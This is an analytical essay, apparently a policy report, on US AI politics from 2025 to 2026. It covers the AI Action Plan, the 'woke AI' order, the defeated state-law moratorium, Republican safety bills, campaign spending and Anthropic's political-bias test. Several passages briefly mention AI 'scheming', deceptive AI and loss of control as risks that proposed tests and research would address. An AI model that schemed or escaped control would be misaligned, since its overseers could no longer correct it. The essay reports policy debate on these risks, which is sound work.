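The AI Action Plan comes closest to addressing loss of control where it acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology. The programme would cover interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against manipulation. The stated reason is that the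 military can't rely on systems whose behaviour it can't predict. Researchers who fear a deceptive AI need the same tools, so the programme could help them even though the plan never mentions their concern.

In the AI Action Plan's section on free speech, officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk management framework. The framework is voluntary, so this would not repeal any legal duty. The instruction doesn't mention "harmful bias", which also appears in the framework, so NIST could read the instruction narrowly and keep that term, or broadly and remove it. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

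In the same section, officials told CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and follow its censorship. This instruction led to the political scores in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek two months later.

### Was this the separation advocates had sought?

On catastrophic risk, the plan is close to the terms Dean Ball set out before he joined the White House. Other advocates found their own requests in it. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, listed proposals that Americans for Responsible Innovation had shared with the administration, including biosecurity, incident response, research on interpretability and control, and testing for national security risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), was "heartened" to see issues from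 its submission included.

The advocates had asked for things this administration was willing to do, but this overlap is weak evidence that they influenced the plan. With thousands of submissions, many items in the plan were bound to match somebody's request. The government was already testing models and restricting chip exports, and a Trump order already included the DNA rule.

The outcome on speech was further from what safety advocates wanted. A clean separation would have meant that officials kept testing for dangers but stopped judging models' answers about politics, which is close to what Peter Kyle had promised in Britain. Trump's officials instead replaced Biden's concerns about bias with their own.

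The order and the plan mostly assigned safety testing and ideological review to different officials. Under the plan, CAISI tests American models for weapons and hacking risks, while purchasing officials check them for ideology. CAISI judges political content only in Chinese models. An American developer can therefore give CAISI early access to an unreleased model without submitting it to someone looking for "woke" answers. This offers some protection against the abuse House Republicans had described, though a later president could divide the work differently.

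Not every advocate had wanted to separate catastrophic risk fully from complaints about ideological bias. The Future of Life Institute had asked in a single submission for mandatory off-switches, a ban on uncontrollable systems, and AI free from ideological agendas. Trump granted a version of the last request but not the other two.

### Is the order itself censorship?

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, called the policy "coerced ideological compliance". It mainly objected that Trump's officials did not define "ideological bias", so developers have to guess what will satisfy them. Its example was Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, who had written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey accused the chatbots of disregarding "objective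 historical facts". Bailey, a state official, was not enforcing the order, but a federal buyer who thinks a ranking of presidents has one objective answer could now raise the matter under a contract.

The objection closely resembles the one House Republicans made against Biden. Trump has more leverage over companies in one respect, because Biden's commitments on bias were voluntary, while a company that breaks Trump's terms can lose a contract and have to pay for the removal of its model. But the terms are public, and a company can choose not to sell to the government.

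In *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (Tech Policy Press), Stewart Gloster (2025), a former deputy national cyber director, expected lawsuits over viewpoint discrimination, in which government penalises speech for the opinion it expresses. She was more immediately worried that agencies might avoid mentioning race or climate in their contracts and grants, and that institutions might censor themselves without outsiders noticing. She also thought the policy would damage security, because foreign states can more easily deceive a government that stops looking for misinformation.

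She conceded that Google's historically false images were "a real design failure". But she argued that a developer can test and retrain a faulty model, whereas a federal rule against whole subjects affects every system built to satisfy it. Her argument overstates what Trump ordered. Stewart Gloster quoted the order as barring any system that "exhibits political or ideological bias", but the order does not contain those words, and Trump did not ban DEI or climate science from training data. She correctly predicted that the policy would spread through procurement language.

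In the order, Trump answered that the government is a customer with no duty to buy a product it considers inaccurate, and that companies remain free to sell that product to everyone else. Critics accept much of this. In a statement collected in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed that the government has more leeway over services for its own use, but said it may not use that power to punish a company for offering other ideas to other customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that, under Supreme Court precedent, the government cannot use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract.

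By that standard, the order is easier to defend than the plan. Trump told agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, which doesn't affect a company's other products. Under the plan, the government would contract only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", which could cover everything a company sells. The budget office followed the order's narrower wording. It also listed customisable instructions among the features agencies may ask about, so a company could give the government separate settings without changing the model for the public.

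Some companies may still find it simpler to change the model for everybody. Trump seemed to hope they would. At the signing he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios. A request from someone who also controls large contracts is hard to distinguish from the informal pressure that Biden's officials put on Facebook, which Republicans condemned. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members include Google, praised much of the plan but complained in Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) that the order was ambiguous and that politics were "infecting" a technical discussion.

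### How safety groups responded

Most safety groups were relieved by the AI Action Plan, because after months of hostile talk from the administration they had expected it to ignore the risks. In Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute thought parts of it were a step in the right direction, but called it a "missed opportunity" to address loss of control and "at best a start".

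The groups agreed closely on what was good in the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the legal research group LawAI, put tests of frontier models for national security risks first and interpretability and control second. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* picked out eight sections, from biosecurity to tracking the location of chips, and called them much better than the administration's rhetoric had suggested. All this praise is subject to Transformer's caution that nobody knew how much money the research would get and that companies still had no obligation to test anything.

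They complained most often about officials' proposal to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, which came three weeks after the Senate rejected the state-law moratorium. Carson objected to it in the statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bullock was less worried because he could identify no significant federal AI funding for states to lose. The Center for AI Safety also criticised the plan for portraying a race that America must either win or lose, and for promoting AI exports to any country willing to join an American alliance.

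They said much less about the "woke AI" order and the cuts to the NIST framework. MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions neither. Bullock's article doesn't mention them either, but it is a list of highlights, so readers wouldn't expect complaints in it. Transformer called the order "less insane than its inflammatory framing suggests", but accepted that officials could abuse it.

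Two groups did object. The Center for AI Safety said the plan took "a partisan view on what constitutes ideological bias", citing the NIST deletions, and warned that officials could use a policy of objectivity to promote an ideology. Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that the purchasing rules might produce useful disclosure, but that officials could use vague language to "suppress valid ethical guardrails" or exclude developers they disliked. She also feared that the rules would alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation and bias, whose votes any lasting safety law would probably need.

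Digital rights groups were far blunter. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth" and saw no reason to remove real risks from the NIST framework. In the same statement, which Iyer also collected, he welcomed the plan's support for evaluations and its attention to the security of AI systems. Safety groups could have taken the same position and still praised the testing. Some may have kept quiet to protect their access to the White House, but they gave no reason in their statements. A group that works mainly on biological weapons or loss of control might also have left the subject to others.

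## What won Republican support in Congress and in campaigns?

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Safety advocates had campaigned hard against the moratorium and needed Republican votes to defeat it. The Republicans who broke with the industry talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights, and very little about bioweapons or hackers. Security arguments played a larger part in Republican bills on chip exports and frontier model testing.

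### How the moratorium failed

The House had put the moratorium into Trump's main budget bill, which it passed on 22 May by a single vote. Few people objected until after the vote. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of Trump's best-known supporters in Congress, hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill. She announced that she would have voted no, which would have defeated it.

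In the Senate, Ted Cruz had to rewrite the measure. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but only if its provisions directly affect the budget. A plain ban on state laws doesn't directly affect the budget, so Cruz's version let a state draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it left AI unregulated for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, according to The Texas Tribune.

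The four Republican senators most strongly opposed to Cruz were Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky. With all 47 Democrats, they would have had 51 votes, exactly enough to remove the provision. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote a protest letter that 16 other Republican governors signed. The governors praised the president's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens.

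Cruz needed to win back only one or two of the rebels, and on Sunday 29 June he reached a deal with Blackburn. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy a singer's voice without consent. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

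The deal lasted about a day. That night the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work, because a state law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, published by Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, includes a statement from more than 130 organisations explaining that states had written many of these laws specifically to deal with AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design". Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that even the ELVIS Act was at risk.

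Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. On Monday night she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell to propose striking the whole provision. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

The margin overstates Republican opposition. Cruz gave up and voted against his own measure, as did every other Republican except Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the entire budget bill. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He may well have been right about the votes, since the outcome had looked uncertain only hours before.

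Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and others, including left-wing groups that hoped to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him.

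His complaint about blue states had some basis. Colorado, for example, had passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. But the moratorium also threatened Texas's rules on AI-generated child pornography and Tennessee's protection for musicians. Because Republican legislatures had just written some of these laws, Republicans were unlikely to believe that state regulation meant "woke AI."

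### The reasons Republicans gave

Opponents on the right had at least six kinds of objection:

- **Children.** Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, feared that the moratorium would undo protections her legislature had just passed. She said "we don't beta-test on our kids".
- **States' rights.** Greene called the moratorium a violation of them, and Paxton called it "federal overreach". This was also the heart of the governors' letter.
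- **Artists.** Blackburn, whose state includes Nashville, told the Senate that states were the ones protecting entertainers, broadcasters and authors while Congress failed to act.
- **Jobs.** Woolf lists unemployment among the worries of Trump's populist supporters. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the moratorium to free trade agreements, which had also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people".
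- **Faith.** Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room*, called the attempt to create something greater than the human mind one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Geoffrey Miller took up the same theme at the National Conservatism conference that September.
- **Catastrophe.** Greene added in her post about the bill that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that giving it free rein could be dangerous.

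Only the last of these resembles the case that safety groups had made to the White House, and Greene put it in very general terms. Concern about children and artists mattered most at the decisive moment, because Blackburn accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared both, then rejected it when she learned that it might not. The governors would probably have objected to any version of the moratorium because they were defending their own powers.

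Even religious opponents did not all want the same thing. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House urging caution, but they said they wanted AI "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. Allen and Miller would have considered that position far too favorable to AI.

Safety groups adapted to this audience. Americans for Responsible Innovation had stressed terrorism and Chinese models in its advice to the White House that spring, but now it lobbied Congress on states' rights and consumer protection. Chris MacKenzie, its vice-president for communications, told The Texas Tribune that new worries about work or online safety were likely to come up within ten years and that state legislators should be free to respond.

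The Alliance for Secure AI talked more openly about loss of control. It planned advertisements for Fox News streaming, the conservative channel Newsmax and the internet, aimed especially at viewers in Washington. The advertisements would remind conservatives that their own politicians, including Cruz, had warned that AI might become superhuman and start "going rogue". This was a clever choice, because viewers who distrust AI researchers might still listen to Cruz, and because Cruz had since dismissed such dangers as theoretical. No evidence connects the campaign to any senator's vote. The flaws of the compromise and the calls from Bannon and Davis are a simpler explanation for Blackburn's reversal.

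The argument about China was more useful to supporters of the moratorium. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, said that "we're in a race with China" and that different rules in every state would slow America down. Safety groups had appealed to the same rivalry in their advice to the White House. They could reply that a state law on chatbots and children makes little difference to that rivalry, but this only answers Kelly's objection and does not give members of Congress a reason to vote against the moratorium.

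Transformer concluded that the vote was more a win for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. It gave much of the credit for building the coalition to Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement. But it thought a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks, like the 2024 California bill that Musk had supported, would probably have passed.

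Blackburn's brief agreement with Cruz is the best evidence for this. She accepted a compromise that offered protection to laws about children and musicians but nothing comparable for laws about catastrophic risk. Still, she was only one senator. Hawley had promised on Bannon's programme to get the moratorium out of the bill, and a governor who cares about states' rights has as much reason to defend a law about bioweapons as one about deepfakes. The bet looks reasonable but far from certain.

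The episode also suggests that Republicans do not reject every rule about content. In May Trump had signed Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act against revenge pornography and sexual deepfakes. Many of the state laws that Republicans fought to keep also restrict what an AI system may produce. Republicans were willing to limit AI outputs when they could identify a victim, especially a child, but objected when officials seemed to be judging opinions. Advocates who never mention content may therefore be more cautious than they need to be with these politicians.

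### Republican safety bills

Hawley went further on catastrophic risk than any other Republican. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing their most advanced models unless they took part. Companies that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day.

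The bill names loss of control, "scheming" by AI systems, and the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists among the dangers to test for. It also covers damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. This is much stronger than the voluntary testing at CAISI, and it explicitly addresses loss of control, which Lutnick had not done. But Hawley did not adopt the narrow remit that Dean Ball recommended. Like Biden's order, his bill combines several concerns, placing jobs and the power of large companies beside the risk of disaster, but it omits the language on equity and misinformation that had angered Republicans.

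Republican sponsors backed bills for quite different reasons, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Leading Republican | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley | Protect AI workers who report dangers or lawbreaking |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley | Make developers submit advanced models for federal tests |
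| GUARD Act, October 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley | Ban AI companions for children |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Representative Jay Obernolte | Order audits of leading developers and suspend some state laws |
| Safety bill outline, November 2026 | Representative Celeste Maloy | Form the basis of a broad safety law |

The security argument fits Cotton's bill best, since the bill is meant to keep American chips out of China. Hawley's ban on AI companions has nothing to do with security. His testing bill draws on both security and other concerns, so it's hard to say which persuaded him.

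Obernolte had a different motive. He had tried to remove "safety" from the American institute's name in 2024, and he wanted one national set of rules for AI. Trump wanted the same, and had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. After defeating the moratorium, Blackburn promoted her own bill, the TRUMP America AI Act, which Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes as an attempt to write the president's call for a national framework into law. Her 2025 vote evidently did not mean that she wanted to leave AI to the states permanently.

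By May 2026 Republicans were openly divided over whether Washington or the states should set AI policy. The conservative nonprofit Building America's Future bought advertisements supporting a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released their 269-page draft. It would require leading developers to undergo audits twice a year and, in return, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte argued that the draft would promote innovation, protect Americans from "emerging risks" and keep the country in the lead. Trahan listed national security first among the threats she named.

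The bipartisan draft offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws. In 2025, Republican leaders had asked states to give up their laws without offering any federal rules. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Transformer headlined its article *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

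House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, including one that would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. But none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes another safety bill that members of both parties were preparing in the Senate.

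By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's survey *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One was a revised proposal from Trahan, and another came from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and had one Republican supporter. It appears to have grown out of an outline that Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Maloy announced on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

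None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. That should please the governors who fought the moratorium, but it omits the part of Obernolte's draft that gave Republicans in Washington a reason to accept regulation. One Republican supporter is a weak start for a bill presented as bipartisan. The sponsors will need more Republicans because the Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 will still lack the 60 votes most bills require, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

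### Money for Republicans

Both sides also tried to elect sympathetic Republicans, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigning as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and campaigns for light regulation and one national rulebook. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It has an arm for each party. By mid-March 2026, though, it had spent only on Republicans in Texas, where its Republican arm, American Mission, accounted for more than three quarters of all AI-related PAC spending in congressional races (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Meta set up separate PACs and gave them $65 million (Popular Information,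 *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*).

On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and said by the end of June that it had raised a total of $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists the group's three PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one that supports both. Because Anthropic sells frontier models, its donation made it easy to accuse safety campaigners of serving one company's commercial interests.

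In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million programme to support Republicans who had backed safeguards. It began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Cotton and two Florida Republicans, Senator Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Choosing Hawley and Cotton combined the populist distrust of big companies with the older Republican worry about China.

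Donalds is a stranger case because campaigners both for and against AI regulation have promoted him. Leading the Future had already promised $5 million for his campaign to become governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its relations with the White House. Support from both sides is better evidence of his political prospects than of his views on AI.

Defending Our Values also ran advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips, and got involved in two crowded Republican primaries for the House. *Two House races take center stage*, a Fox News report (Macias, 2026), describes it as a conservative PAC trying to preserve the Republican majority. Meanwhile, Public First was helping Democrats who wanted to end that majority. This is consistent with wanting allies in both parties, but a Republican who noticed could fairly question the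 group's loyalty.

Particle News found that both networks' advertisements in the early primaries mostly dealt with immigration, Trump and health care rather than AI. The networks wanted to elect friendly candidates and evidently judged that other subjects would win more votes. Primary results therefore can't show whether a message about AI safety persuades Republicans.

### The November 2026 results

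Most of the Republicans that Public First's AI safety network supported lost. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) lists Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. The industry's network supported Singer's Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz. The Democrats that Public First's network supported did well, including Scott Wiener, who wrote the 2024 California safety bill.

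Ricketts was the exception among the Republicans. His victory may not show that the security pitch worked, because he was a sitting senator in a conservative state and had other wealthy backers. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

The established politicians in Public First Action's advertisements seem to have been safer choices. Hawley wasn't up for election. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists the Senate seats and governorships that Democrats captured, and none are in Arkansas or Florida, so Republicans apparently held Cotton's and Moody's seats and the governorship that Donalds wanted.

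Republicans backed by the industry fared no better. Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general-election races, supported the Republican in each and lost all three. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's victories came in safe seats, which are weak evidence of its influence. In White's analysis of the crypto industry, the main crypto PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

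Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, which is enough to explain why Republicans on both sides of the AI debate lost. Measuring the effect of safety money would require comparing the Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who didn't, and the published tallies don't include that comparison. By one count in Gage, PACs favouring regulation outspent the industry's PACs on the elections, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

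Voters cared about AI, but often their concern was data centres near their homes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger about data centres as one reason for Democratic victories. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, noted that more people named government corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. The poll question combined AI with data centres, so the results don't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

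A newer kind of campaign group may make Republican support harder to keep. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance set out to punish politicians close to the AI industry. Together they opposed ten candidates in the general election, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes it hard to attribute those losses to the groups' spending. She says the groups aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, which is the opposite of what Public First wants. If they succeed, Republicans who support regulation will appear to be helping the Democrats.

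### What polls and experiments suggest

Ordinary Republicans were about as uneasy about AI as Democrats. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figures include people who lean toward each party.

Gallup asked that year whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent of Americans said yes, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. The wording favored regulation, because someone who cared only about data security could agree. Still, the result suggests that most Republican voters, unlike the House Judiciary Committee, didn't equate AI safety with censorship. Safety advocates had more trouble with the party's politicians and activists than with its voters.

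To learn which argument changes minds, researchers need to give different messages to randomly chosen groups, which polls alone don't do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe.

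The experiments found no sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, which researchers in AI ethics had long feared. This weakens one reason for keeping the two agendas apart. But the experiments don't show that an advocate can safely raise both subjects with a Republican senator, who may react to the word "bias" very differently from the average participant.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured willingness to act instead of concern. In a trial published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about one of several harms from AI and then reported what they would be willing to do about it. On an index where environmental harm scored highest, at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

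The index ranks the harms against one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The trial also left out children's use of AI companions, the harm that American politicians have found most compelling. Still, its results match the pattern in the United States, where many more people turned out against data centres than against superintelligence.

Neither experiment tested the security pitch on Republicans. Safety groups had designed that pitch for officials and members of Congress, a few hundred people whom no survey samples well, and it could persuade Cotton or Ricketts without persuading voters. For the wider public, the best available evidence favours messages about visible, local harms. Messages about extinction made readers more worried in one experiment but were the least effective at motivating readers to act in the other.

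## Did the Trump administration stop treating safety work as "woke"?

The administration only partly stopped treating safety work as "woke". In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Three months earlier he had called Anthropic, the developer best known for its interest in safety, a "woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. For much of that spring his officials fought Anthropic in court while asking for its help with computer security.

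### Sacks's accusation

The quarrel began in October 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk that called AI a "real and mysterious creature". He argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, who had helped design Trump's order against "woke AI", replied on 14 October that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

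Sacks used the word "woke" about a week later, in a reply to Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, who had called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks said the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted this as a reference to Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws and its support for the California law SB 53.

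SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and doesn't regulate the opinions a chatbot expresses. Sacks's label would have fit Colorado's law on discrimination by AI better, since that law at least deals with fairness. Safety advocates had spent a year explaining that preventing disasters has nothing to do with fairness or chatbots' opinions, but Sacks, one of the president's main AI advisers, still grouped them together.

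The exemption also weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a law that leaves small companies alone does little to harm them. But 404 Media pointed out that many of the industry's critics agree with Sacks that talk of danger makes AI companies look more powerful and valuable, though it thought he and Elon Musk were badly placed to complain about companies influencing policy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), without mentioning Sacks. He listed the company's work for the administration, including a $200 million Pentagon agreement, and noted that Anthropic had praised the AI Action Plan. He quoted Vance with approval and sided with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley on keeping American chips out of China. He said Anthropic preferred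 a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Most of this is the security and competition pitch that the Washington safety groups had used. Amodei also addressed bias, which those groups had mostly avoided. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its major rivals. He also cited a Stanford study of perceived bias, in which people rated many other companies' models as more slanted. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply and warned that anyone can make a model look partisan by picking out certain answers.

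### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Three weeks later Anthropic published its own test for political bias. Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and that campaign probably explains some of the timing. But according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company had been training Claude for political balance since early 2024 and had reported bias assessments since February 2025, five months before Trump's order.

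The test uses pairs of requests on one contentious topic, written from opposite political positions. A model might have to argue for the Democrats' approach to health care and then for the Republicans'. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded each pair on three questions:

- Did the model help both sides equally, with similar depth, effort and evidence? Anthropic calls this even-handedness.
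- Did it acknowledge opposing views?
- Did it refuse the request?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Musk's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. Anthropic considered these four too close to rank. If that is right, Claude was about as even-handed as Grok, which was built by one of the loudest critics of "woke AI". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

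Anthropic tested Claude and also used Claude as the judge, which invites doubt. It checked the grading by having other models repeat some of it. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

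The test conditions are a more serious problem. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, to which it had recently added instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. It acknowledged that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5's lower score may therefore be partly due to the set-up, although Gemini came first without a system prompt.

Even-handedness is also a narrow idea of fairness. A model can get full marks by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 mentioned the other side's case in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, the two highest figures it reported. The test also didn't check whether the essays were true, which is the first requirement for models in Trump's order. If the evidence favours one party's claim, a model that gives both parties equally strong support will score well for balance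 despite being inaccurate.

Anthropic accepted that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and published its prompts so that others could run the test or improve it. OpenAI was also measuring political bias, and had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less of it than its previous models, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted. The White House budget office suggested the same method to federal buyers that December, so Anthropic already had the kind of evidence those buyers might want.

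On 4 December Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025), he met administration officials and senators from both parties, and talked about export controls and the importance of winning the AI race. That same day, Anthropic's leaders were negotiating with the Pentagon over a contract that turned out to matter far more than anything Claude said about politics.

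### What the Pentagon wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it forbade to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would kill without a human deciding. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

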